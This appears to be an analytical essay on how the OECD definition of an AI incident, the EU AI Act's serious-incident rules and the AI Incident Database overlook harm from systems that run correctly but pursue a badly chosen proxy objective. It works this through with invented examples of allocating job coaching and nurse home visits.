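# How AI incident definitions leave out failures of the objective

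## Incident definitions and systems that pursue the wrong objective

An AI incident is, loosely, an event in which an artificial intelligence system harms someone or something, or nearly does. Researchers, international organisations and regulators collect reports of incidents, much as aviation authorities collect accident reports, because people who know how earlier systems did damage have a better chance of preventing the next case. Some collections are public databases that draw mainly on news stories, while others consist of reports that companies must by law file with a government.

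Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that the definition of an incident affects what people monitor, report, classify and investigate. Where a law relies on the definition, it also helps determine which companies have obligations and liabilities. A harm outside the definition does not trigger a reporting deadline or get counted, and investigators have no reason to open a file on it. Anyone who uses the counts to learn which AI systems do damage will underestimate whatever the definition left out.

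Definitions of an AI incident vary. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote one that other reporting schemes have since built on. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines "serious incidents", which must be reported. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, use a third definition. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the cases these editors found difficult, at a time when the catalogue held more than 750 incidents. Harms that occur without a visible mishap are among the difficult cases for any such definition.

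### Execution failures and failures of the objective

An execution failure is harm from a system that does not do what its makers specified, such as a server that goes down, a car that drives through a red light, or a face-recognition program that matches the wrong man. An objective-level failure is harm from a system that correctly carries out a badly chosen task or pursues a badly chosen target as specified. People end up worse off than they needed to be even though the software runs and its predictions are accurate.

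Researchers have described objective-level failures for years under other names. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) uses the term "specification problems" for cases in which a system meets its literal goals but also causes harms that the designer did not anticipate or intend. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) attributes these failures to a mismatch between what a designer wanted, which it calls the ideal specification, and what the designer actually built, which it calls the design specification. This notion is broader because the specification includes the training environment and the training algorithm as well as the goal.

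Many of these failures involve a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the outcome people care about. Designers use proxies because the real outcome is often slow or expensive to measure, and sometimes impossible. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of schools using graduations to measure academic success and hospitals using readmissions to measure quality of care. The paper uses the term "proxy-construct mismatch" for cases where a proxy captures the underlying aim only imperfectly.

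*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, notes that a specified criterion can differ from the human objective without the difference having consequences. Anyone who observes a failure still has to determine whether it came from the specification, what the system learned, its execution, or some mixture of these. Showing that a proxy did damage therefore requires comparing what happened under it with what would have happened under a different criterion.

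### An invented example: 1,000 coaching places

A hypothetical employment service has 10,000 jobseekers and enough coaches for 1,000 of them. Coaching raises the share who find work from 75% to 80% among the half with good prospects, and from 25% to 45% among the half with poor prospects. A machine-learning system predicts each person's chance of finding work and gives the coaching places to the 1,000 people with the highest chances, all of whom have good prospects. The service's documentation promises a placement rate of 75% among the people it coaches, and the actual rate is 80%.

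Of the 1,000 people with a place, 800 find work, but 750 would have found it anyway, so the coaching adds 50 jobs. If the same places had gone to 1,000 people with poor prospects, 450 would have found work instead of the 250 who would have found it without coaching, a gain of 200 jobs. The system's ranking therefore produces 150 fewer jobs than that policy would.

| Who gets the 1,000 places | In work with coaching | In work without it | Jobs added | In work among all 10,000 |
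|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prospects (the system's choice) | 800 | 750 | 50 | 5,050 |
| Poor prospects | 450 | 250 | 200 | 5,200 |

The 150 is a net figure, because moving the places would give people with poor prospects 200 more jobs and people with good prospects 50 fewer. It also depends on an assumption that Liu and colleagues call "no interference", which here means that a coached jobseeker does not take a job that another jobseeker would otherwise have had. If coaching mostly redistributed a fixed number of vacancies, the loss would be smaller.

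*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) is about the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. It sets G = M + ξ, where G is the intended goal, M the proxy and ξ the discrepancy between them. Let M be a person's chance of finding work with coaching, and G the amount that coaching adds to that chance. Half the people have good prospects, with M = 0.80 and G = 0.05, and half have poor prospects, with M = 0.45 and G = 0.20. The discrepancy is then −0.75 for the first group and −0.25 for the second. In each case it is minus the chance of finding work without coaching, which M includes but G leaves out. The average gain from coaching is 0.125 across everyone, but only 0.05 among people whose M is above 0.5. A case belongs to the strong form of the law when the expected goal falls as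 selection on the proxy gets stricter, as it does here.

The promised placement rate doesn't protect anybody either. People with good prospects find work 75% of the time on their own, so the service would meet the promised rate even without coaching them. If it gave the coaching places to the people who gain most from them, its placement rate would drop to 45%, below what it promised.

American job-training centres once worked under a comparable rule. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, a federal programme, a centre could earn extra budget for its next trainees if the current ones did well enough at the end of training or within a few months of it. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) explains that the scheme included no estimate of how the same people would have fared without training. The rule gave a centre a reason to practise what economists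 call cream skimming, which means picking people who will help it reach its short-run targets over people who would gain more in the long run. The paper found that the short-run measures were weakly, and sometimes perversely, related to long-run gains, but that cream skimming itself made little difference to efficiency in either direction. The invented figures make the gap wide, but in an actual programme it may be narrow, and picking the people with the best prospects is efficient where they also gain the most from training.

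Some public employment services rank people by their predicted risk of long unemployment and start with those at highest risk. According to *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), a 1993 law requires American states to predict which unemployed people will still be out of work when their regular benefits end, and to use the prediction in deciding who gets extra job training. Zezulka and Genin (2024) report in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution* that the Flemish service contacts jobseekers at high risk first, while Austria planned to concentrate its help on a middle group. Among the invented jobseekers, the Flemish order would put coaching where it does the most good, but only because those at higher risk happen to benefit more in this example, which need not be true elsewhere. Liu and colleagues describe a 2003 study of the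 American profiling scheme which found that the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

A service could instead rank people by how much the help would benefit them, and estimates of that benefit can be useful. In a simulation on the records of 32,148 unemployed people in Switzerland, Zezulka and Genin gave each person the programme with the highest estimated effect for that person, among those with free places. Long-term unemployment was about 1.5 percentage points lower than under random assignment. However, *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) reports that real datasets can hold too little information to predict who will benefit, and that ranking by risk still tends to do better than a lottery. Experienced staff may not predict this well either. In *A Formal Model of a Performance Incentive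 System*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) cite evidence that caseworkers in an American programme and in Switzerland predicted individual gains poorly. A service can therefore choose a bad proxy even if no one there was careless.

### Malfunction, event and victim

Incident definitions differ in wording, but three tests recur in them, alone or in combination.

Under a malfunction test, harm counts only if the system departed from what its makers intended or documented, or from the way it normally runs. Any rule of this type uses an observed-deviation criterion, meaning that someone must be able to point to a departure. The test fits the way engineers watch their systems. Sidhu and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for signals such as anomalies and values that cross a threshold. The test also fits the field's history. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) finds in the AI Incident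 Database an inherited focus on failures of implementation, which invites an emphasis on technical causes. An engineer who read every log at the coaching service would find no departure, because the predictions were accurate, the ranking was correct and all 1,000 places were allocated according to the rule. The service also beat its only published target, which is 75%. If it adopted the better policy, it would miss that target and set off any alarm tied to it.

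An event test requires an occurrence that somebody can date. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) draws its cases from two public databases that each define an incident as a single event, one of them as a "sudden" one, and warns that harms which build up with no single triggering event are unlikely to appear there. Even well-known cases can be hard to date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm, and Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear when the problematic components entered the process or when the harm can be said to have ended. The coaching service could at least name the day it switched its system on, but nobody lost a job that day. The loss consists of jobs that people did not get over the following months, so it has no specific date.

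An identifiable-victim test requires that somebody can point to a person, or sometimes a group, as harmed. Under the system's ranking, 3,750 people with poor prospects remain out of work. If coaching never prevents anyone from finding a job, 200 of them would be in work had the places gone to their half of the list. These 200 are statistical victims, people whom a policy harms and whose number is known, but whom nobody can identify individually. Any one of the 3,750 has about a 5% chance of being among them. Even for a person who was certain to have received a place under the other policy, the chance is only 27%, because 750 of every 1,000 such people fail to find work without coaching, and coaching would have changed the result for 200 of those 750.

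Better record-keeping would not solve this. Each jobseeker either gets a place or does not, so records can show only one of the two outcomes. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A trial that assigned places at random within each half of the list would show the 5-point and 20-point gains, because those are group averages, but it would not identify the individuals whose outcomes depended on getting a place.

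The lack of names also removes the usual way of finding harm that the operator has missed, which is through reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They argue that detecting incidents with diffuse effects may rely entirely on reports from those affected. But a jobseeker with poor prospects who remains unemployed has little to report. She knows that she did not find work, like three quarters of the people in her position, and she may never learn that a ranking existed. If reports did come in, someone would have to decide how to count them, and Sidhu and colleagues list how to count harm that one model spreads across many people as an open problem in the field.

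All three tests raise a causal question, because a definition of AI incidents has to connect the harm to the AI system. People ordinarily apply the but-for test, which means asking whether the harm would have happened without the factor in question. The answer is usually plain when a driverless car runs a red light and hits a cyclist. But Paeth and colleagues observe that the question is "inherently counterfactual" and that the answer can be unattainable, and their editors also encounter harms that are "potentially unobservable at the individual level". The coaching service presents both difficulties. For an individual, the but-for question can only be answered with a probability. For the group, it has an exact answer, but only after somebody has chosen a comparison policy, the alternative way of deciding against which to judge the system. The ranking creates 50 jobs compared with no coaching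 at all, but loses 150 compared with coaching people with poor prospects.

The service has met its target, its software works and no one has complained. The question is whether the 150 missing jobs count as an incident under the OECD definition, the EU AI Act and the rules of the AI Incident Database, and, where they do not, which test excludes them.

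## The OECD definition of an AI incident

OECD experts and government delegates discussed drafts of a definition from 2022 to early 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, published the result. An AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system, through its "development, use or malfunction", directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four kinds of harm:

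- injury to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A serious AI incident involves a more severe form of these harms, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure. Perset and Aranda aligned this category with the draft EU AI Act but left each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious.

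### Malfunctions, events and circumstances

Under this wording, an incident can result from an AI system's development, use or malfunction. Harm from using a system can therefore qualify even if the system does exactly what its makers specified. Harm from development can qualify even before anyone deploys the system, for example when a company infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material.

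The OECD could have narrowed its definition with an observed-deviation criterion, but it did not. In *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*, Perset, Aranda and colleagues (2023) reviewed definitions from other fields and found that technical standards usually treat incidents as unexpected or unplanned events. The systems-engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 uses the words "anomalous or unexpected", and the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 limits hazards to potential harm from malfunctioning behaviour. Both wordings contain an observed-deviation criterion, so the coaching loss would fall outside similar rules.

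The OECD's own working draft was narrower in another respect, because it covered only "an event" in which an AI system caused harm. The final text adds circumstances and series of events. In ordinary English, a circumstance can be an ongoing state of affairs, such as an allocation rule that stays in force for a year, so an incident doesn't need a specific date. Perset and Aranda explain that the longer phrase allows for smaller incidents that accumulate into a serious one, and add that the harm from a serious incident can be prolonged.

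The point about accumulation is of little help with the coaching example, because each of the smaller items must already be an incident. Moving one place from a person with good prospects to a person with poor prospects would add only 0.15 of a job on average. It makes more sense to treat the ranking rule as a single circumstance and the 150 missing jobs as its combined effect.

Readers who rely on the OECD's shorter versions of the definition may miss this option. The OECD's introductory article on the terms, *Name it to tame it*, gives the full definition but also summarises an incident as "an event" in which the development or use of AI results in actual harm.

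### Harm to groups and financial harm

The definition does not require an identifiable victim either. Perset and Aranda include harm to groups, communities and society as a whole, and they count people who share a characteristic or activity as a community. Jobseekers with poor prospects fit that description. In the OECD's 2023 review, Perset and colleagues had already noted that discrimination can disadvantage a community and still be difficult to observe in any single individual.

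It is less clear which of the four kinds of harm covers the missing jobs. Perset and Aranda place financial harm under harm to property, and people who stay unemployed go without wages. But Perset and Aranda do not settle whether wages never earned are a financial harm in the way that stolen money is. The case for a violation of rights would be stronger if, say, most of the people with poor prospects were disabled and the ranking broke discrimination law. Nothing in the example suggests this, and a badly chosen objective can be lawful. Long unemployment may also damage people's health, but somebody would have to show that separately.

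### What "leads to" leaves open

The definition requires actual harm, but that harm can go unseen. The 150 jobs are missing whether or not anyone investigates, but without a trial or a comparable study nobody has evidence of the loss.

The AI system must also lead to the harm. Because the definition includes harm caused "indirectly", the coaching system can still count even though it only ranks people, while staff do the coaching and employers do the hiring. However, the definition gives no basis for choosing which alternative policy to compare the ranking with. The ranking does no net harm compared with no coaching, but it leads to 150 fewer jobs than coaching people with poor prospects, and 75 fewer than a lottery for the same places, which would add 125.

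A legal definition of harm can include a comparison. Perset and colleagues cite child protection law in the United Kingdom, where one way to assess harm is to compare a child's health and development with what one could reasonably expect of a similar child. Such a rule could still miss the coaching loss. Uncoached jobseekers with poor prospects find work 25% of the time, as one would expect of similar jobseekers under the same ranking. The loss appears only when they are compared with similar people under a different policy.

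Participants in the OECD's workshops warned that the causal chain behind an incident may be hard to prove, and they wanted reporting guidelines to distinguish causing an incident from contributing to one. One version of the working draft had "allegedly" in brackets before the harm, which would have allowed disputed causal claims, but the final text leaves it out.

On the text alone, the coaching service has had an AI incident if a reader compares it with the better policy and counts forgone wages as financial harm to a group. The malfunction, event and victim tests do not rule this out. A reader who compares the service with no coaching at all will find no incident, and the definition allows either comparison.

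### AI hazards

An AI hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, and they write that hazards can arise from a system's design, training and operating context as well as from the model itself. Ranking jobseekers by their chance of finding work is a design decision. An analyst who suspected that people with poor prospects gain more from coaching could have reported the ranking as a hazard before the service switched the system on. She would not have needed a trial, because the harm only has to be plausible.

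The hazard category fits less well once the service has handed out the coaching places. Some people have already lost out by then, so calling this a hazard would classify harm already under way as potential harm. The missing comparison matters here too, because someone who compares the service with no coaching at all sees no incident that the hazard could lead to.

According to the workshop notes in the 2023 review by Perset and colleagues, experts discussed a category of hazard that has no equivalent in the 2024 definition. It included deployments "reasonably suspected of having already caused unidentified incidents". The coaching service would belong in this category from the time an economist had good grounds to doubt the ranking until somebody measured the loss.

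### What the common reporting framework asks

In 2025 the OECD added a standard set of questions for incident reports and left the 2024 definitions unchanged. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) collects 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes and selects 29, of which seven are mandatory. A reporter must supply a title, a description, supporting material and some personal details, and state the type of harm, its severity and how the AI system relates to the incident.

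The date of first known occurrence and any figure for the size of the harm are optional. Reporters can describe the people affected in broad categories such as workers or consumers. A report on the coaching service could therefore satisfy the framework without a date or a named victim. It would need supporting material, but the framework has no question about which policy the reporter compared the system with.

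The mandatory question about the system's relation to the incident is harder to answer. Reporters can select one or more of six categories or add their own.

| Relation to the incident | Meaning | The coaching service |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | A malfunction or erroneous output is the primary reason | No, the predictions were accurate |
| Contributing factor | The system played a supportive or secondary role | Possible, but the ranking was the main factor |
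| Failure to act | The system missed an issue that people expected it to handle | No, nobody asked it to estimate gains from coaching |
| Overreliance and intentional misuse | People depend on the system too much or abuse it | Arguable, since staff followed the ranking |
| Human error | A developer, operator or user made a mistake | The closest fit, if the choice of target was a mistake |
| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | The system works as intended but breaks the law | No known breach |

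The framework's human error category includes developers' mistakes that lead to unintended outcomes even though the system may function as intended. Its example is a data scientist who trains a model on flawed data and gets incorrect predictions. The coaching system's predictions are correct, and a careful team can choose a bad proxy, so "error" doesn't describe what happened well.

Whenever Perset and colleagues describe a system as functioning as intended, they class its relation to the incident as indirect. This brings back a weak form of the observed-deviation criterion. The definition still covers the coaching loss because it includes indirect links. But a researcher who searches the reports for harm that AI caused directly will mostly find systems that got something wrong.

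### How the monitor selects cases

The OECD's public record of incidents does not yet come from reports of this kind. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes cases from the news, and the OECD is still developing a process for open submissions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure that has applied since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into clusters. The monitor retrieves the clusters that carry AI-related tags.
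2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each cluster and filters out those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.
3. The models repeat the exercise on the individual articles, using their content. The cluster takes the most common label among its articles, and it drops out if none of them describes an incident or a hazard.
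4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm, and checks whether the cluster belongs with an existing entry.

About 1,000 clusters a day go through this process. The OECD says in one place that they yield around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that they yield 30.

An "event" in the monitor is therefore a group of news articles, which is much narrower than an "event, circumstance or series of events" in the definition. The OECD's *Event Registry data* page describes such clusters as a measure of news impact. The monitor's timing also suits sudden occurrences, because it adds articles to an event for four days and later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. A study of the coaching service published a year after the launch would produce an entry about the study, with the date of the news.

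Once a news story exists, the models apply the definition broadly. In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a survey as an incident. The survey found that employers had asked 19.1% of the American workers they replaced with AI to come back, and it involved no single event or named victim. The monitor also listed a plan by the airline Qantas to cut 850 jobs through outsourcing and AI. Nothing had malfunctioned and the airline had not yet made the cuts, but the machine-written explanation describes them as a realised harm and a violation of labour rights.

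The monitor can classify forecasts and warnings as hazards. It listed a prediction by the head of Germany's employment agency that AI might eliminate around 800,000 jobs over 15 years, although the entry's summary also mentions new jobs in other sectors. It also listed a warning by Bulgaria's ombudsman that automated reviews of disability decisions could wrongly deprive people of payments. The explanations for the three employment entries do not compare the outcome with what would have happened without AI or under a different policy.

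The explanations also use labels such as "complementary information" and "beneficial use", which do not appear in the published method. Outsiders therefore cannot fully reconstruct how the models assign labels.

Judging by these entries, the coaching service could get into the monitor if newspapers covered it. An article about a trial that found 150 missing jobs would resemble the survey of replaced workers, and a critic's warning about the ranking would resemble the ombudsman's. The label might depend on whether most articles described the loss as real or as possible. In the example, however, nobody has run a trial or complained, and any journalists who wrote about the service would probably report that it had beaten its placement target.

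The monitor would therefore leave out a case that the definition can include, because it can only count harm that a journalist has described, while the definition also covers harm that nobody has noticed. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor's cases are probably only a subset of all incidents and hazards. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's material into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time. A falling share can mean that newspapers covered a harm less even though the harm continued, and a harm that newspapers never covered does not appear in the trends at all.

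The OECD plans to add court rulings, decisions by supervisory authorities and open submissions to its sources. Open submissions would let an economist with trial results report the coaching service without waiting for a newspaper to cover it. Court rulings would help less, because a jobseeker with poor prospects cannot prove that she in particular would have found a job without the ranking.

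## The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident

Unlike the OECD definition, the EU AI Act creates a duty to report serious incidents. The duty applies to high-risk AI systems. The two main kinds are AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I), and AI for sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about access to public services (Annex III). The invented coaching system would probably count as high-risk under Annex III, because a public authority uses it to decide who gets a public service.

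Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that causes, whether directly or not, at least one of four kinds of harm, which lawyers call limbs:

- (a) a death, or serious harm to somebody's health;
- (b) a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- (c) a breach of duties that EU law imposes to protect fundamental rights;
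- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's list of harms resembles the OECD's, but the opening words of its definition are narrower. They mention only an incident or malfunctioning, and omit the development and use of a system. If a system works as specified and its use causes harm, the Act covers the case only if it counts as an "incident".

### Who reports, to whom and by when

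Article 73, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page, requires providers to report serious incidents. A provider is a company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. It must report to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where the incident occurred, as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. There are also final deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) becomes aware of the incident.

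| Kind of serious incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Most cases | 15 days after becoming aware |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement (a breach of EU law that harms collective interests in several member states) | 2 days |

A provider that does not yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The market surveillance authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and in cases under limb (c) it also informs the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. National authorities must notify the European Commission immediately.

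The time limits run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so nobody has to date the harm itself. A provider could in principle meet the deadline for a loss that built up over a year by reporting it within 15 days of reading a study that revealed it. But the 15 days don't start until the provider knows about the loss, and the coaching service has no such study.

### Incidents and malfunctions in the draft guidance

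The Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that industry has broadly criticized the undefined and vague terms in Article 3(49), which make it hard for companies to set up reporting procedures. Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, and the Commission published a draft on 26 September.

Paragraph 8 of the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* describes an "incident" in three ways. The Commission first observes that other EU laws generally define incidents by their actual or potential negative consequences, which would fit the coaching loss. It then calls an incident a "not planned/programmed deviation in the characteristics of performance", and finally cites a shortened form of the OECD's definition. The second description is an observed-deviation criterion. The coaching service planned and programmed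 its ranking, so the ranking is not an incident in that sense.

The Commission's sentence about deviation resembles part of the EU's medical-device rules, which a footnote in the draft quotes. Under those rules, incidents include a "malfunction or deterioration in the characteristics or performance" of a device and also "any undesirable side-effect", which a device can have while working exactly as designed. The Commission's sentence has no equivalent of the side-effect category.

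Under paragraph 10, a system malfunctions if one of its functions does not perform as intended, or if the system falls short of the performance that the provider stated in its technical documentation. The coaching system has not malfunctioned by either test, because it ranks people as intended and exceeds its documented placement rate of 75%.

Paragraph 10 refers to the functions of the AI system, which the provider describes in its own documents, rather than to the designers' wider purposes. Under the documented standard, the better policy would count as the malfunction, because its placement rate is 45%. An economist might object, with some force, that designers do have purposes beyond the quantity they tell a system to predict, and that this service was meant to get people into work, which the ranking does badly.

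If the documentation had instead promised at least 100 added jobs for every 1,000 places, the actual figure of 50 would count as a malfunction. Paragraph 10 can therefore cover a failure of the objective if the provider states performance as a gain over some alternative. A provider has little reason to do so voluntarily, because it can check a placement rate by counting but needs a trial or a similar study to check how many jobs the coaching added.

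The Act's wording also gives a reason to read "incident" more widely, because it hardly needed both "incident" and "malfunction" if each means a deviation. The European Commission comes close to this point in paragraph 9, where it infers from the wording that a malfunction is not an incident. But in paragraph 11 it advises against a strict distinction and treats the extra word as emphasis on malfunctions. It gives one set of examples for both words: misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour".

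Of these, "unexpected system behaviour" comes closest to covering the coaching case, but it applies only if "behaviour" includes the effects of a decision on people's lives. The service expected everything the system did, but did not expect to lose 150 jobs as a result. Misclassification doesn't fit. Although 200 of the 1,000 people the system selected remain out of work, the system gave each person an accurate probability and never predicted that all of them would succeed.

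### A causal test that removes the malfunction

Article 73 refers to a causal link between the AI system and the serious incident. Paragraph 13 of the European Commission's draft describes a different link, between the incident or malfunction and the harm. The incident or malfunction is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or would probably not, have occurred without it. This is a but-for test, and its result depends on what one imagines had not happened.

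Removing the whole AI system means imagining that the service allocates coaching in another way, while removing only the malfunction means imagining the same system working properly with the same objective. In many accidents, this difference doesn't matter. If a faulty driverless car hits a cyclist, removing either the car or the fault would have prevented the collision.

The difference matters when a system works as specified. Let Y(s, d) be the number of people in work when the service uses system s with deviation d, and let d = 0 mean that nothing deviated. Paragraph 13 compares Y(s, d) with Y(s, 0). If nothing deviated in the first place, the effect is

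Y(s, 0) − Y(s, 0) = 0,

and this holds for any s, however bad its objective. Under the coaching service's ranking, 5,050 people are in work. Take away a malfunction that never happened and 5,050 people are still in work. The figure of 5,200 under the better policy does not enter the comparison, because reaching it requires a change to s.

Now suppose a software fault leaves 100 of the 1,000 coaching places empty. The other 900 add 45 jobs, and all 1,000 would have added 50, so removing the fault would bring back five jobs. The test attributes five lost jobs to the fault and none to the ranking, although the ranking caused the loss of 30 times as many.

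A regulator could try to avoid this by treating the ranking itself as the incident and removing it. It would then need to decide what to replace the ranking with, and neither the draft nor the OECD definition has a rule for that choice.

Even a regulator who decided that coaching should go to people with poor prospects would have trouble applying the word "probably". An unemployed jobseeker who was certain of a place under that policy had only about a 27% chance of getting a job through it, so the harm to her would probably have occurred anyway. The loss is clear for the group, but the draft does not explain whether a provider should apply the test to a person or to a group. The phrase "in its concrete form" suggests a particular harm to a particular person.

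The Commission's draft illustrates indirect causation with examples. In one, a system misreads a medical image and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis. In another, a credit system incorrectly flags someone as unreliable and a lender refuses the loan. In a third, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk and the doctor misses a condition. In each of these, one can imagine the same system without the error. A fourth example, about recruitment, has no obvious error.

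### The same arithmetic with patients

The coaching loss would not count as a serious incident under Article 3(49), even without a deviation test, because unemployment is not a listed harm. Limb (d) covers serious harm to property, which the European Commission explains in terms of repair costs, replacement, and damage that makes a thing unusable for its purpose. The Commission mentions effects on people's livelihoods only as a way of judging how serious a loss of property is. Wages that someone never earned are even harder to fit under this heading than under the OECD's broader idea of financial harm.

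To see how much the deviation test alone excludes, we can keep the numbers and change the outcome. Suppose 10,000 patients have just left hospital and nurses can visit 1,000 of them at home. Visits raise the share of patients who stay out of hospital for the next year from 75% to 80% among the half with good prospects, and from 25% to 45% among the half with poor prospects. A system predicts each patient's chance of staying out of hospital and sends the nurses to the 1,000 patients with the highest chances.

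Under this system, 4,950 patients go back into hospital. If the nurses visited 1,000 patients with poor prospects instead, 4,800 would. The system's choice therefore leads to 150 more patients in hospital. The draft explicitly counts a condition that requires hospitalisation as serious harm to health, so limb (a) covers the harm.

The provider still has nothing to report under the draft. The predictions were accurate, and the nurses followed the ranking. If the documentation said that 75% of visited patients would stay out of hospital, that was accurate too. The system in the Commission's example wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, whereas this one correctly identifies the patients who will probably return to hospital and then sends the nurses to other patients.

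A fault would make the patients' case reportable, though showing that it caused harm might be difficult. If a bug cancelled visits to 100 of the selected patients, about five more of them would go into hospital. No one could tell which five, but if the patients' outcomes are independent, the chance that the bug caused at least one hospital admission is above 99%. The provider would need an authority that accepts this sort of evidence about a group.

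| Lost outcome | System works as specified | A fault leaves 100 places or visits unused |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Not reportable: no deviation, and the harm is not on the list | Not reportable: the harm is not on the list |
| Health | Not reportable: no deviation | Reportable, if evidence about a group is enough |

The table assumes that the software is not a medical device. If it were one, or a safety component of one, Article 73(10) would limit reports under the AI Act to point (c) of the definition, and the medical-device rules would cover the harm to health.

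Requiring a deviation has practical advantages. Few allocation rules are the best possible, so if every shortfall counted as an incident, providers would have to report most of their systems all the time. A provider can notice and describe a crash or a drop in accuracy within 15 days. Elsewhere in the draft, the European Commission worries about excessive reporting and warns of a flow of information that requires no action. But it also writes that the reporting duty should give authorities an early warning of potentially harmful patterns, and 150 additional hospital admissions under one scheduling rule would be such a pattern.

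### Discrimination without a malfunction

The draft's treatment of fundamental rights is hard to reconcile with a strict deviation test. Limb (c), unlike the other three limbs, does not contain the word "serious", but the European Commission reads it narrowly in paragraphs 24 to 26 to keep minor cases away from the authorities. The Commission says that only infringements that significantly interfere with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale" should be reportable. The draft does not quantify "large scale".

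Paragraph 26 gives three examples. A recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. A credit scoring system excludes people who have a name from a certain region or live in certain neighbourhoods. A biometric system frequently misidentifies people from different ethnic backgrounds. Later paragraphs add four more, from sectors where other EU laws already require incident reports and the AI Act adds only the duty to report infringements of rights:

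- An electricity system decides where to cut power by using a proxy for household income, and low-income areas lose supply.
- A maintenance system ranks the replacement of water pipes by a variable that correlates with the ethnicity of a neighbourhood, which delays access to safe water.
- A lending model uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods.
- An insurance tool infers genetic conditions from pharmacy purchases and raises the premiums of people who have them.

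Of the seven examples, only the biometric one mentions an error. The other six systems may be doing exactly what their makers trained them to do. A recruitment model that learned from an employer's past decisions can reproduce the employer's prejudices very accurately, and a lender may have chosen postcodes because they predict default. (In the electricity example, "proxy" means a stand-in for a characteristic of the customers, rather than a measure that the system optimises in place of its real goal.)

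The Commission doesn't explain how these cases pass the test in paragraph 13. It may treat unlawful discrimination as a deviation in itself, on the assumption that no provider is allowed to intend it. Or it may consider an infringement of rights enough for limb (c), whatever the system's makers intended. On either reading, the law provides a standard outside the provider's own documents, whereas the ranking of jobseekers has no such standard.

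EU equality law defines discrimination by comparison. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage compared with others, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. An investigator of the recruitment system therefore knows what to change in a but-for test. She asks whether the employer would have seen the candidate's application if the candidate had been a man, and she doesn't first have to work out the best way to recruit people.

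The coaching service could fall under limb (c) if its ranking put a protected group at a disadvantage. Suppose all 5,000 people with poor prospects are disabled and nobody else is. Disabled people then get none of the 1,000 places. EU law forbids disability discrimination in access to vocational guidance and training, so the service would have to justify its ranking. To show that the ranking is necessary, it would have to consider alternative policies and explain why a less damaging rule could not achieve the same aim. If it could not do so, and an authority considered the scale large enough, the ranking could be a serious incident without any malfunction.

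The legal comparison still does not measure the 150 missing jobs. A lottery would remove the disadvantage between the groups by giving half the places to disabled people, who are half of the jobseekers, but it would produce 75 fewer jobs than coaching people with poor prospects. Conversely, the original ranking would give disabled people no places even if coaching helped both groups equally and no jobs were lost overall. Limb (c) can cover failures of the objective that coincide with unequal treatment, but equality law provides no basis for comparison where people with poor prospects share no protected characteristic.

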